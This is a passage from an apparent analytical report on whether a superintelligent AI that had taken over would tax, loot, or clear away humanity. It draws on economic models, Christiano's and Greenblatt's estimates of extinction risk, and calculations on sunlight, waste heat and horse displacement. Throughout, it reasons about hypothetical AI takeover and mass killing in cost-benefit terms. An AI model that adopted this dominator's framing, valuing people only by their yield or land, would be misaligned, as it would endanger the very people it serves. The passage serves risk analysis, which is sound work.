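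Thompson's version works the same way. People produce only what they need, which leaves too little to be worth stealing. The AI can then ignore them or pay them to produce more. If ignoring them is worth 30 to it and the zinc is worth 40 on delivery, it pays in advance as long as its discount factor over the wait is at least 30/40, or 0.75. So even this AI needs some patience, but only enough to wait for one delivery.

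Leeson also notes that the method failed for villages that held their wealth as slaves or cattle. They could not make it disappear, and impatient caravans plundered them. Travellers rarely mentioned credit of this kind in the first half of the century, when slaves were the main trade, but often mentioned it later, when ivory, rubber and wax had become more important. Withholding work protects only goods that have not yet been produced, so it is no defence against a dominator that wants the land people live on. The caravans also went home after trading, whereas a dominator that stays can try to force people to produce.

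### Three conditions, slavery and short-sighted AI

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is short-sighted. If any of these conditions is missing, the AI has a reason not to take everything.

He extends this to slavery. A patient AI that owned people would provide food, medical care and education whenever these raised the total it could extract over time, and it would avoid torture that made them less productive. He calls this a shield against gratuitous cruelty, but it does not protect people from cruelty that increases what the owner can extract. An owner who finds that fear makes people work harder, for example, has a reason to use it.

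Some AI safety researchers hope to build systems that care only about the near future, because such systems would have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that if a short-sighted system did become powerful, it would loot. This is true in his model, but the model assumes the AI is already in control. A short-sighted system may be less likely to gain control, and a designer would have to weigh that against its worse behaviour if it did.

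### Clearing the people away and replacing them

The monopolist in Thompson's third model can trade, tax or steal, but it cannot remove the population and use the land for something else. Even after it has stolen everything, the people remain and still produce 10 a period. The model's worst outcome is therefore what this report calls looting, and Thompson never compares taxing with stripping.

Under the accounting rule, if the yield stays at T = 30 and the clearing value L is fixed at 500, then, ignoring upkeep and guards, taxing beats clearing when 30/ρ > 500. This requires a discount rate below 6%, whereas Thompson's own condition allowed rates up to about 29%. With a fixed L, patience still protects people, but the ruler must be considerably more patient.

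But cleared land usually goes on producing, and then L is not fixed. Suppose the dominator can take the people's 100 now, spend 120 on removing them and building machines in their place, and collect 32 a period from the machines, starting next period. Replacing the people this way is worth 100 − 120 + 32/ρ. On the same timing, taxing is worth 30 + 30/ρ and looting is worth 100 + 10/ρ.

| Discount rate | Tax | Loot | Clear and replace | Best course |
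|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,530 | 600 | 1,580 | Clear and replace |
| 10% | 330 | 200 | 300 | Tax |
| 40% | 105 | 125 | 60 | Loot |

The impatient dominator loots, as Olson and Thompson would expect, and the moderately patient one taxes. The most patient one clears the people away, because an extra 2 per period forever is worth more to it than the one-time cost of the change. With these numbers, taxing is best only when the discount rate is between 4% and about 29%.

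A patient ruler is thus less likely to loot people but more likely to replace them with something more productive. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, since software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. If he is right, and the superintelligence has no better investments elsewhere, whether it keeps people depends mostly on whether anything else could produce slightly more with the same land and materials. Olson's rancher similarly looks after his cattle while they are the best use of the ranch, and sells the herd when wheat pays better.

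This option hardly existed for kings and warlords. A king who emptied a province had fields with nobody to work them, so L was low and the choice was between taxing and looting. The historical record that supports Olson comes almost entirely from such rulers, so it is weak evidence about a dominator that can build its own workforce.

Thompson argues in a footnote that people would remain worth keeping because of comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to leave a task to someone who is worse at it if your own time is more valuable elsewhere. An AI might be better than people at making zinc and still leave the work to them while it designs nanomachines. This explains why it would not want to spend its own time on zinc, but not why it would leave the land and energy in human hands if simple machines could make better use of them.

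He briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He argues that such an AI would have little reason to steal, and that the danger would come from side effects such as pollution, which people might pay it to reduce. But an AI with no use for human labour may still want people's land, which it can take. If it wants nothing that people have, it is unclear what they could pay it with.

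## The case that sparing a population costs almost nothing

A dominator may have a better use for land than the people living on it do, but still let them stay because the land is a tiny part of what it owns. Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, think a superintelligent AI would be in this position once it could use the resources of space, and that even slight concern for people would then be enough to save them.

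### A billionth or a trillionth

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano urged Soares to quantify the argument. Christiano guesses that an AI could increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion by killing everyone. Most of this gain comes from speed, because building industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI a little. He guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He considers the energy in the biosphere, which Soares emphasised, negligible by comparison.

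Christiano then compares this cost with what people would spend on things they care little about. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the whole species, and a billionth is about $100,000. He thinks most societies would give far more than $100 a year to all sorts of such things, including treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI would need to care only that much about the civilisation that built it to spare it.

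But humanity's minor causes come from billions of people with different interests, and an AI with a few strong goals might have none. Christiano replies that preferences form in messy ways, so most minds probably don't end up with simple and coherent ones. That may be right, but it is a guess about AI psychology, and it isn't more likely to be true just because sparing a population would take few resources.

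Greenblatt reached similar figures in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research. He expects that keeping people alive would delay an AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. He also distinguishes three things an AI might preserve. Preserving the Earth would take the most resources, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually have. Keeping people alive in their bodies would take less, because the AI could boil the oceans and house everyone in a shelter. Keeping people only as uploads, which are copies of their minds running on computers, would take the least, which he estimates at around a trillionth or possibly less. A dominator that cared barely enough to spare people might therefore not preserve the Earth for them.

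A delay loses very little because the expansion of the universe takes billions of years to carry galaxies out of reach. If, for illustration, everything within reach slipped away evenly over ten billion years, a year's delay would lose one part in ten billion of it, and a month's delay about one part in 120 billion.

### Sunlight and food

The Earth is a disc of radius r = 6,371 km as seen from the Sun, at a distance of d = 150 million km. By the time sunlight has travelled that far it covers a sphere of area 4πd², and the Earth catches πr² of it. Its share is

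r²/4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky's $77.18 is the same share of a $170 billion fortune.

An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would find it harder to spare the Earth's sunlight than one might expect from how small a share of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so keeping a gap lined up with the planet would take effort. The collectors would also give off enough heat to cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

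The gap would also have to be much wider than the Earth, because light reaches us from every part of the Sun's disc. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the light bound for the Earth passes through a circle about 860,000 km across, which is roughly one part in 70,000 of the area of a complete shell of collectors. About one collector in 70,000 would have to be edge-on at any moment to let that light through. Most of the light passing through the gap would miss the Earth, but the AI could catch it by building more collectors farther out.

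One part in 70,000 of the Sun's light is about 30,000 times what the Earth receives, but the Sun is only one of about a hundred billion stars in our galaxy. For a dominator that expects to use even one galaxy, the lost sunlight is less than one part in a quadrillion of the total, so the delay in getting started matters far more.

The people themselves need very little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, nearly 500 trillion times as much. People need more energy than their bodies run on, but all the energy humanity now uses, about 20 trillion watts, is only one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output. The sunlight that falls on the Earth is more than 8,000 times what humanity uses, which is one reason a shelter would take far fewer resources than preserving the planet.

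Guarding people would add little to the energy needed to sustain them. In the discussion under Soares's post, Carl Shulman argues that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to each person, and that these would use little energy compared with the person's body.

### Waste heat and the price of waiting

Almost all the energy machines use ends up as heat, so a large enough industry would make the Earth too hot to live on even if it released no carbon dioxide. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates this effect for an Earth-like planet. Human energy use today adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have emitted.

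Let S be the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere and A the fraction that the planet reflects. The planet then absorbs S(1 − A)/4 watts per square metre on average. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If industry adds Q watts per square metre, the temperature therefore rises from T₀ by

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

For the Earth, S is about 1,361 watts per square metre, A is about 0.3, and T₀ is about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. The formula gives these results:

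| Energy use compared with today | Added heat, watts per square metre | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.04 | 0.01°C |
| 100 times | 4 | 1.2°C |
| 1,000 times | 40 | 11°C |
| 10,000 times | 400 | 80°C |

The planet would take time to reach these temperatures because the oceans warm slowly. But the formula leaves out some effects that would make the warming worse, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat than fusion or fission, because the Earth already absorbs most of the light that falls on it, but they would take up land.

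Balbi and Lingam conclude that a planet whose energy use grows by about 1% a year could become uninhabitable within about a thousand years. This fits the last row of the table, since a ten-thousandfold increase takes about 925 years at 1% a year.

An AI could get there much sooner. In *The industrial explosion*, the research group Forethought estimates that robots controlled by cheap AI could double in number about once a year at first, and eventually every few weeks or days. It estimates that energy use could grow only 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold before expansion has to continue beyond the Earth. At one doubling a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes about 13 years. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026), a speculative paper, puts the thermodynamic limit about 26 years after the invention of a superintelligence. Energy use would grow roughly 10,000-fold in that time if it doubled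 every two years.

To keep the Earth livable, then, the dominator has to move its industry into space earlier than it otherwise would. Suppose it stops at 100 times today's energy use when it could have gone on to 10,000 times. The last hundredfold increase, which is 6.6 doublings, now has to happen in space. If industry grows as fast there as on the Earth, the dominator loses no time. If it grows more slowly,

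delay = 6.6 × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth)

If industry doubles every week on the Earth and every two weeks in space, the delay is about six and a half weeks. If the doubling times are one year and two years, the delay is 6.6 years, far longer than Christiano or Greenblatt expects. Their estimates of the delay therefore require either very fast growth by the time heat becomes a problem, or industry that grows almost as fast in space. Their estimates of the loss are safer, because at one part in ten billion for each year of delay, even 6.6 years would mean a loss of less than a billionth.

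The dominator has to decide whether to spare people at the start, when it has only the Earth and sparing them means giving up the largest share of what it owns. By the time it would have reached 10,000 times today's energy use, a dominator that respected the heat limit and had built nothing in space yet would have only 1% of the industry it could have had. Once it has collectors around the Sun, leaving light for the Earth means giving up about one part in 70,000, and the share is smaller still once it has spread to other stars. The early sacrifice is tiny if the dominator weighs its whole future, but enormous if it cares mainly about the next few years.

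Resource pressure usually makes a population less safe. In this case the clearing value may well rise, but the dominator's total wealth rises much faster, so keeping a population that survives the first few years takes a smaller and smaller share of that wealth. This makes the population safer if the dominator is willing to give up a certain share of its wealth to keep it, but not if the dominator values it at a fixed amount.

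### When slight concern fails

Greenblatt gives three conditions under which very slight concern would not save most people from industrial expansion. One is that the AI is impatient enough to count a month's delay as a loss of much more than one part in a million. A discount rate of just 5% a year is enough, since a month's delay is then a loss of about 0.4%, or 4,000 parts in a million. Greenblatt argues that an impatient AI is less likely to take over, since it cares less about later gains and is more willing to make deals with people.

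Another is a race between several AIs that cannot coordinate. An AI that slows down to protect people may lose a large share of its resources to the others, even though the delay would barely reduce their combined resources. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

The AI might also never get round to sparing the population. People and organisations rarely do well at small aims that need few resources and have little to do with their main work, because each one takes some attention and effort. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a massive industrial expansion might do better, and he considers this kind of failure plausible but unlikely.

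Very slight concern would also do little to prevent killings that help an AI seize or keep power, or to restrain an AI that actively wants people dead. Christiano points out that when so few resources are at stake, a tiny preference in either direction decides whether people live, including a tiny preference for them to die.

### How Greenblatt reaches 50% deaths

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs (ones that go badly against their developers' intentions) took over, about half of the people alive at the time would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He counts forced uploading as death if the person would object to it on reflection, and he also counts changing people so much that they become someone else. He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years because of the takeover.

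He starts with industrial expansion. He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that one of the conditions above would make a small motive insufficient. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, which he rounds to a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then makes two small adjustments in humanity's favour, because the AIs might care a good deal about people, which he thinks is perhaps 30% likely, or might not want to expand quickly. This leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

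| Cause of death | Greenblatt's estimate of deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% of people in expectation | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | About 25% of people in expectation | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, close to his overall figure of 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die from all causes combined. That adds about 26% (0.75 × 35%), bringing the expected share of people who die to roughly half.

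These are rough guesses, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort. The most important guess is the 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little. One commenter on the Redwood Research post accepted the general argument but put that chance at no more than 10–15%. Replacing 85% with 15% and keeping the other numbers lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70% to 12%. Both estimates assume that sparing people takes few resources.

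In a later comment on the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend one part in ten billion of their resources on keeping people alive at only about 35%. He is optimistic mostly because someone else might compensate them for doing it, either aliens that the AI meets or partners in acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate still cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. He thinks there is about a 75% chance that trade would give an AI enough reason to keep people alive, if it cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

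In the same comment he became somewhat more pessimistic. He raised his estimate to about 35% for industrial expansion killing more than half of humanity, or doing something equally bad to them, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. So he thinks large numbers of people could well die, even though he believes it would take almost nothing to save them.

### A cheap favour still needs a motive

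Yudkowsky's billionaire comparison is a good answer to people who think an AI would leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. It works less well against Christiano and Greenblatt. They think the AI may well have a reason to spare people, and a billionaire who wanted you to have $77.18 would hardly notice the expense.

The billionaire also has a reason to refuse that may not apply to the AI. Giving $77.18 to each of the world's eight billion people would cost him more than $600 billion, over three times his fortune, while the AI has only one humanity to spare. But the AI could use the same sunlight in countless other ways, most of them unrelated to people.

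In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI might not spare people even if doing so took few of its resources. You could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but you probably don't. Most people also don't give the nearest anthill the small amount of sugar that would keep it well fed. An AI would leave people the 800 gigawatts they need only if it cared more about their survival, or what followed from it, than about anything else it could do with that power.

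An AI could prefer that humans survive and still fail this test. Suppose it values human survival at 1 and gets 0.01 from each gigawatt it uses for something else. The 800 gigawatts are worth 8 to it elsewhere, so it takes them, even if it already has trillions more. A commenter raised a similar objection under the Redwood Research post, and Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. His conclusion follows from that definition, but he is assuming more than a faint preference for people to live.

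Soares agrees that an AI might well care slightly about something like humans. But in his replies under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he expects it to build something it likes better than actual people, much as humans who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. In the post itself, he says that making an AI care even a tiny bit about us is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. Greenblatt thinks some respect for what existing creatures want is reasonably likely to arise even without a serious effort to produce it. He points out that humans have some of this respect, even though it is a narrow target among all the things a mind could value. However, humans are only one example, and AIs develop very differently.

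Both sides accept that a completely indifferent dominant power would not spare people. Greenblatt expects everyone to die if AIs have effectively all the power, don't care about people, and have nothing to gain from others by keeping people alive. *But why would the AI kill us?* is about this case, and Christiano mainly objects that Soares did not ask how likely it is. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also holds that a superintelligence would need few resources to keep humans alive, but that their survival is secure only if the AI is aligned enough with their interests that letting them die isn't an easy choice. Training on human writing might plausibly give the AI about as much concern for us as we would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, if we found that one already existed.

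## Whether a population produces more than it costs to keep

Christiano and Greenblatt ask what an AI would give up by keeping people who produce nothing for it. An AI that profited from people would not need to care about them to keep them. Economists often expect that people will always have something worth buying, because of comparative advantage. Thompson relied on this principle when he argued that a superintelligence might leave zinc-making to humans.

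### Comparative advantage in numbers

A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than someone else would. Take a machine and a person who can each spend the day growing grain or making parts (the numbers are invented):

| | Grain in a day | Parts in a day | Parts given up per kg of grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 kg | 100 | 1 |
| Person | 5 kg | 1 | 0.2 |

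The machine is better at both jobs, but the person gives up fewer parts for each kilogram of grain she grows. If she splits her day evenly between the two jobs without trading, she gets 2.5 kg of grain and half a part. If she instead grows grain all day and sells 2 kg to the machine's owner for one part, she ends up with 3 kg of grain and a whole part. The owner gains too, because growing that 2 kg with the machine would have meant making two fewer parts. Any price between 0.2 and 1 part per kilogram leaves both of them better off.

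This example assumes the person has a field and enough to live on. Now suppose machines multiply until there are plenty for both jobs, and land becomes scarce. A machine can still grow 100 kg in a day, but the rent on its field is 60 kg, which leaves 40 kg for the machine's owner. The person needs a twentieth of a field to grow her 5 kg, and the rent on that is 3 kg, so her day's work is worth 2 kg. If she needs 3 kg a day to live, she starves on her wages, even though she still has a comparative advantage in grain and farmers would hire her for slightly less than 2 kg.

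She still grows 5 kg and needs only 3, so her yield, y, exceeds her upkeep, m. But her surplus, y − m, is only 2 kg, which is less than the 3 kg her plot would earn without her (ρL in the accounting rule). Where workers have to rent land, wages can therefore fall too low to live on long before y falls below m.

If she owned the land, she could live on the 3 kg she received in rent and earn another 2 kg by working. She is in trouble only if somebody else owns it, and a dominant power can always make itself the owner.

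### The cookie and the doctor

Yudkowsky makes the same objection with the billionaire who would not give away $77. You could get the money by selling him a cookie only if he valued it at more than $77 and couldn't buy one for less elsewhere. Likewise, people could get the sunlight they use through trade only if they made more with it, by the superintelligence's standards, than the superintelligence could. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they did. He adds that trading with Native Americans was not necessarily more profitable for Europeans than taking their land.

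The best defence of human work is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion. He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but it runs on computing power, or compute, which will always be limited. Suppose a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour doing a doctor's work and $2,000 doing an electrical engineer's, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Using the compute for medicine would give up $1,000 of value, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human, even though the AI is five times as productive at the job.

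Smith says cheaper compute doesn't threaten this argument, because a richer society finds more uses for AI and bids up its price. This may happen, but in his own example the human doctor's income depends on it. If the price of the compute fell from $2,000 to $900, a patient would gain $100 by going to the AI, so the human doctor could charge no more than $100. Below $800, the patient would choose the AI even if the human worked for free. The doctor would then have to find work in which AI had a smaller advantage, and that work might pay very little.

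Smith also accepts that his defence works only for constraints that apply to AI but not to people. Compute is one, but energy isn't, since people need it too. If more energy were all it took to make more compute, owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. He thinks chip factories are a tighter limit for now, because the cost of building one has roughly doubled every four years. In a recent introduction to the essay, he supports legal limits on how much land and energy data centres may use. If people need such a law to keep their food supply, the law is protecting them, rather than comparative advantage.

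### Working horses

England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, decades after railways and steam engines had taken over some of their jobs, but fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* on The Geography of Transport Systems, writes that all of them could have kept working at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered their feed.

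The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, counts fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. Tractors did the work faster and more cheaply. According to one study that Csorba cites, using a tractor instead of mules for certain jobs cut operating costs per acre by up to half.

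A farm horse also took up a lot of land. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that each one ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Feeding the country's horses and mules took 93 million acres in 1915 and only 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the freed cropland to grow food and fibre for people. Horses and mules had also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture. Most of it went to dairy cows and beef cattle, which had become a better use of the land.

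Horses disappeared fastest from places other than farms, where their number fell from about 2.1 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925. Cars and trucks had taken over their work, and Smith points out that a town horse also needed a stable on expensive land and a lot of human time. Farms kept horses and tractors side by side for decades. One reason, according to Olmstead and Rhode, is that the spread of tractors affected the prices of horses and feed. As tractors replaced horses and freed land, crops probably became cheaper, which would have made the remaining horses cheaper to keep. Removing part of a population can therefore make the rest more worth keeping, although for most horses this only delayed their replacement.

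Farmers could reduce their herds by not breeding replacements, but they also sold many horses and mules for slaughter. By Csorba's figures, the number that American plants made into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, equaled 6% of the fall in the horse and mule population in 1940 and 49% in 1956. *The Vanishing "Cayuse"*, a newspaper item, describes what happened to half-wild horses on the western range. A government statistician wrote that they had no value as saddle or work animals but some as chicken feed or dog biscuit, and most states let local authorities round up and sell unclaimed ones.

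Some working horses survived on small cotton and tobacco farms in the South, where a tractor was not worth its cost. But two-thirds of the farms that worked horses or mules in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year, and about 15% of the animals on farms did no farm work or were only for riding. The United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, about a fifth of the number on farms alone in 1918. A preference for keeping a population, the v in the accounting rule, can therefore save millions of animals and still not be enough to maintain most of the original population.

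The economist Wassily Leontief (1983) predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* that the human role in production would shrink as the horse's had on farms. He had also noticed that output per worker, a common measure of productivity, hides this decline. If 100 horses bring in a harvest of 1,000 tonnes, each accounts for 10 tonnes. If tractors then replace 90 of the horses and the harvest stays the same, output per horse rises to 100 tonnes, even though horses are less worth keeping than before. Rising output per worker is therefore not evidence that a population is becoming harder to replace.

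### Cattle and the search for something better

Cattle are a useful comparison because people still keep them for profit. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says we haven't yet taken cows apart largely because we don't know how to make anything more useful from the same materials. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, the number of cattle could collapse as the number of horses did. He expects a capable AI to keep trading with people only until it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine it doesn't have to pay.

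As with replacing taxpayers with machines, the new use must be better by enough to cover the cost of the change. Cattle can also graze rough land where crops grow badly, so a farmer gains little by clearing them from it. Soares doesn't estimate when a better use for people's matter would become available, which depends on the technology and on what the AI wants to produce. If the AI wants something that only people can make, keeping them might remain the best use of that matter for a long time.

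### Wages beside machines that can do every job

Economists have tried to work out what would happen to wages if machines could do all the work that people do. Wages are a reasonable guide to what a dominator would do, even though it need not pay them. An efficient owner of everything would move land and energy to whoever could produce the most with them, as a competitive market does, although people in a market keep what they own.

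Matthew Barnett sets out a simple model in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, which appeared in January 2025. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Output is

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

where L is labour, human or artificial, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. (L and A here have nothing to do with clearing value or the Earth's reflectivity.) The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is aY/L. If AGI multiplies labour while factories and roads grow more slowly, there is less capital for each worker and the wage falls.

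AGI could also build factories, so suppose that labour and capital both grow n-fold while technology and land stay the same. Output grows by a factor of nᵃ⁺ᵇ, and the wage changes by a factor of

nᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻¹ = n⁻ᶜ

The wage falls at a rate that depends heavily on c, which measures how much land matters. If wages start at 20 times subsistence, labour and capital must grow about 22,000-fold before wages reach subsistence when c is 0.3, and about ten trillion-fold when c is 0.1. Technology could easily improve enough in that time to keep wages up.

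Barnett therefore thinks wages may well rise for years after AGI arrives. In the long run, though, he thinks technology will run into physical limits. Growth of only 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, limited land and energy would cause wages to fall. If all workers were human, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers would die and the shortage of labor would push wages back up. With AGI, wages could stay below human subsistence, because machines can keep working for any wage that covers their energy. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance that they will before 2125.

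A population can shrink in this way without anyone starving. If demand from machines keeps raising the price of housing and food, couples may decide that they can't afford children. People need about as much food as they always have, while engineers can keep lowering the cost of running a machine. Landowners would gain from the rising price of land, but their descendants would be safe only if nobody sold the land or took it.

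Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more hopeful result by leaving land out. In his model, compute can do any job at some finite cost, and the supply of compute keeps growing. Wages settle at the value of the compute it would take to replace the worker:

wage = (output from one more unit of compute) × (units of compute needed to replace the worker)

If replacing someone takes 50 units of compute and each unit could produce $2 a day elsewhere, that person earns $100 a day. Some jobs may remain entirely human, but they pay less than the compute needed to automate them could produce elsewhere, because otherwise it would be worth automating them.

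This seems to conflict with the idea that each side should specialise in its comparative advantage. Restrepo explains that when one trading partner is much larger, it makes both goods and sets their relative price, and the smaller one adjusts to that price. Machines would have to do some of every essential job, because a job left entirely to a fixed number of people would hold back the growth of everything else.

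Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. If they did, a representative group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AI, and produce what they used to produce. That would be more than the economy lost when they left, so total output would rise. This is impossible, because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can. The argument is valid if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if the zone needs land or energy that the AI economy could use, which is the case that worries Barnett and Yudkowsky. He replies that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that the combined income from wages and land would rise in any case. People gain from this rise in combined income only if they still own the land.

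Even in this model, people become a negligible part of the economy. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ calculations a second for a human brain and 10⁵⁴ for all the computers that could eventually exist. Eight billion brains would contribute less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. A dominator would still earn something from each person it kept, but losing them all would barely reduce its income.

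The change could come suddenly. In his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says automation probably raises wages up to some threshold, after which they collapse. While enough tasks still need people, each new machine makes human work more valuable. Past the threshold, workers crowd into the few remaining human tasks and are no longer scarce. Someone who had watched wages rise for years would have no warning of the collapse. Restrepo finds that the path depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, wages adjust gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the obstacle is working out how to automate a task, wages can drop sharply when somebody succeeds.

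In a newer model, *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), people help build the AI. For a replaceable task, firms pay the lower of the worker's wage and the price of AI. Once AI is cheaper, all the replaceable workers move into producing it, so they are still useful. This may describe the next few years well, but it stops being true once AI can build more AI without them.

| Model | What is scarce | When people stop covering their upkeep |
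|---|---|---|
| Noahpinion | Compute, because chip factories are hard to build | When more energy is enough to make more compute |
| Epoch AI | Land and energy | When technology improves too slowly to make up for crowding, perhaps before 2045 |
| Restrepo | Compute and human skill | Never for workers as a group, unless land or energy is also scarce |
| *The Economics of Transformative AI* | People, until machines can do enough of the work | Possibly soon after automation passes a threshold |
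| *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* | People who can help to build AI | Not while building AI still takes people |

The models are more alike than their conclusions suggest. People continue to produce more than they cost to keep if machines are scarce and land is plentiful, and stop if the reverse is true. The reverse seems more likely in the long run, since machines can make more machines and the amount of land on Earth is fixed. Using resources from space would ease the shortage, but someone would have to bring those resources to people or move people to them.

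### Rulers who no longer live off their subjects

In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) answered his own comparison with horses by writing that human beings can reason and, in a democracy, vote. He wanted governments to shorten the working week and make up the lost income. In *Life after work*, an essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to live much better on investments and other income even if wages collapse. Barnett warned in his earlier article that people could also lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

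Pensions, benefits and property rights need a government willing to protect them, and governments have been willing partly because they depended on people for taxes, work and soldiers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) argues that those who control advanced AI will lose this reason to invest in people, much as rulers with oil can neglect their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need human participation, and that replacing it with AI could leave people powerless without any AI seizing control. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Jean-Paul Carvalho, 2025) treats a similar danger as serious but unlikely, a tail risk in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

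The evidence from oil is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income. A government with oil can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a large security force. But countries with oil differ from others in many ways, and some were dictatorships before they found oil. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed this by comparing countries with their own past over much longer periods. They found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make countries more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only from about 1980, after governments had taken control of oil income that used to go to foreign companies. Norway was already a secure democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

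A second income also doesn't obviously give a ruler a reason to treat people worse. Suppose a ruler collects 30 a year from its subjects and then finds oil worth 970 a year. Ruining the subjects would now cost it only 3% of its income, but that is still 30 a year. Its encompassing interest in their output is as large as before in absolute terms, and an efficient optimiser would not throw it away.

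Oil can still change a ruler's choices by making power more valuable. In Robinson's model, rulers with more to lose are less willing to build roads that might help others overthrow them. This does not apply to a dominator that nobody can overthrow, and voters could not be expected to restrain it either.

In one respect, AI is worse for the population than oil. An oil well takes up little land and cannot do a farmer's job, so finding oil hardly changes what people could produce or what the ruler would gain by removing them. Machines that can do every job lower y by reducing what people's work is worth, and raise L because they need land and energy that people are using. A ruler with nothing to fear from its subjects would respond to both changes.

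## Patience, delay and the return on other investments

A population can bring in more than it costs and still be a worse investment than the alternatives. Economists had mostly blamed overfishing on open access, since no fisher has a reason to leave fish that someone else will catch. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark considered a single owner who controlled the whole stock and wanted the largest profit over time. He found that even this owner might make the most money by hunting the animals to extinction.

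### The herd and the bank

In the simplest version, harvesting costs nothing and every animal sells for the same price. Let x be the number of animals alive, K the most the habitat can support, and r the rate at which the herd grows when it is small. Each year the herd adds

rx(1 − x/K)

animals, a pattern that biologists call logistic growth. One more animal left alive changes this yearly growth by r(1 − 2x/K). If the owner sells the animal, he can invest the money and earn ρ on it. He does best to go on selling until the two returns are equal:

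r(1 − 2x/K) = ρ, which gives x = (K/2)(1 − ρ/r)

With r = 4% and room for 100,000 animals, the results are as follows.

| Discount rate | Herd the owner keeps | Yearly harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 37,500 | 938 |
| 2% | 25,000 | 750 |
| 3% | 12,500 | 438 |
| 4% or more | 0 | 0 |

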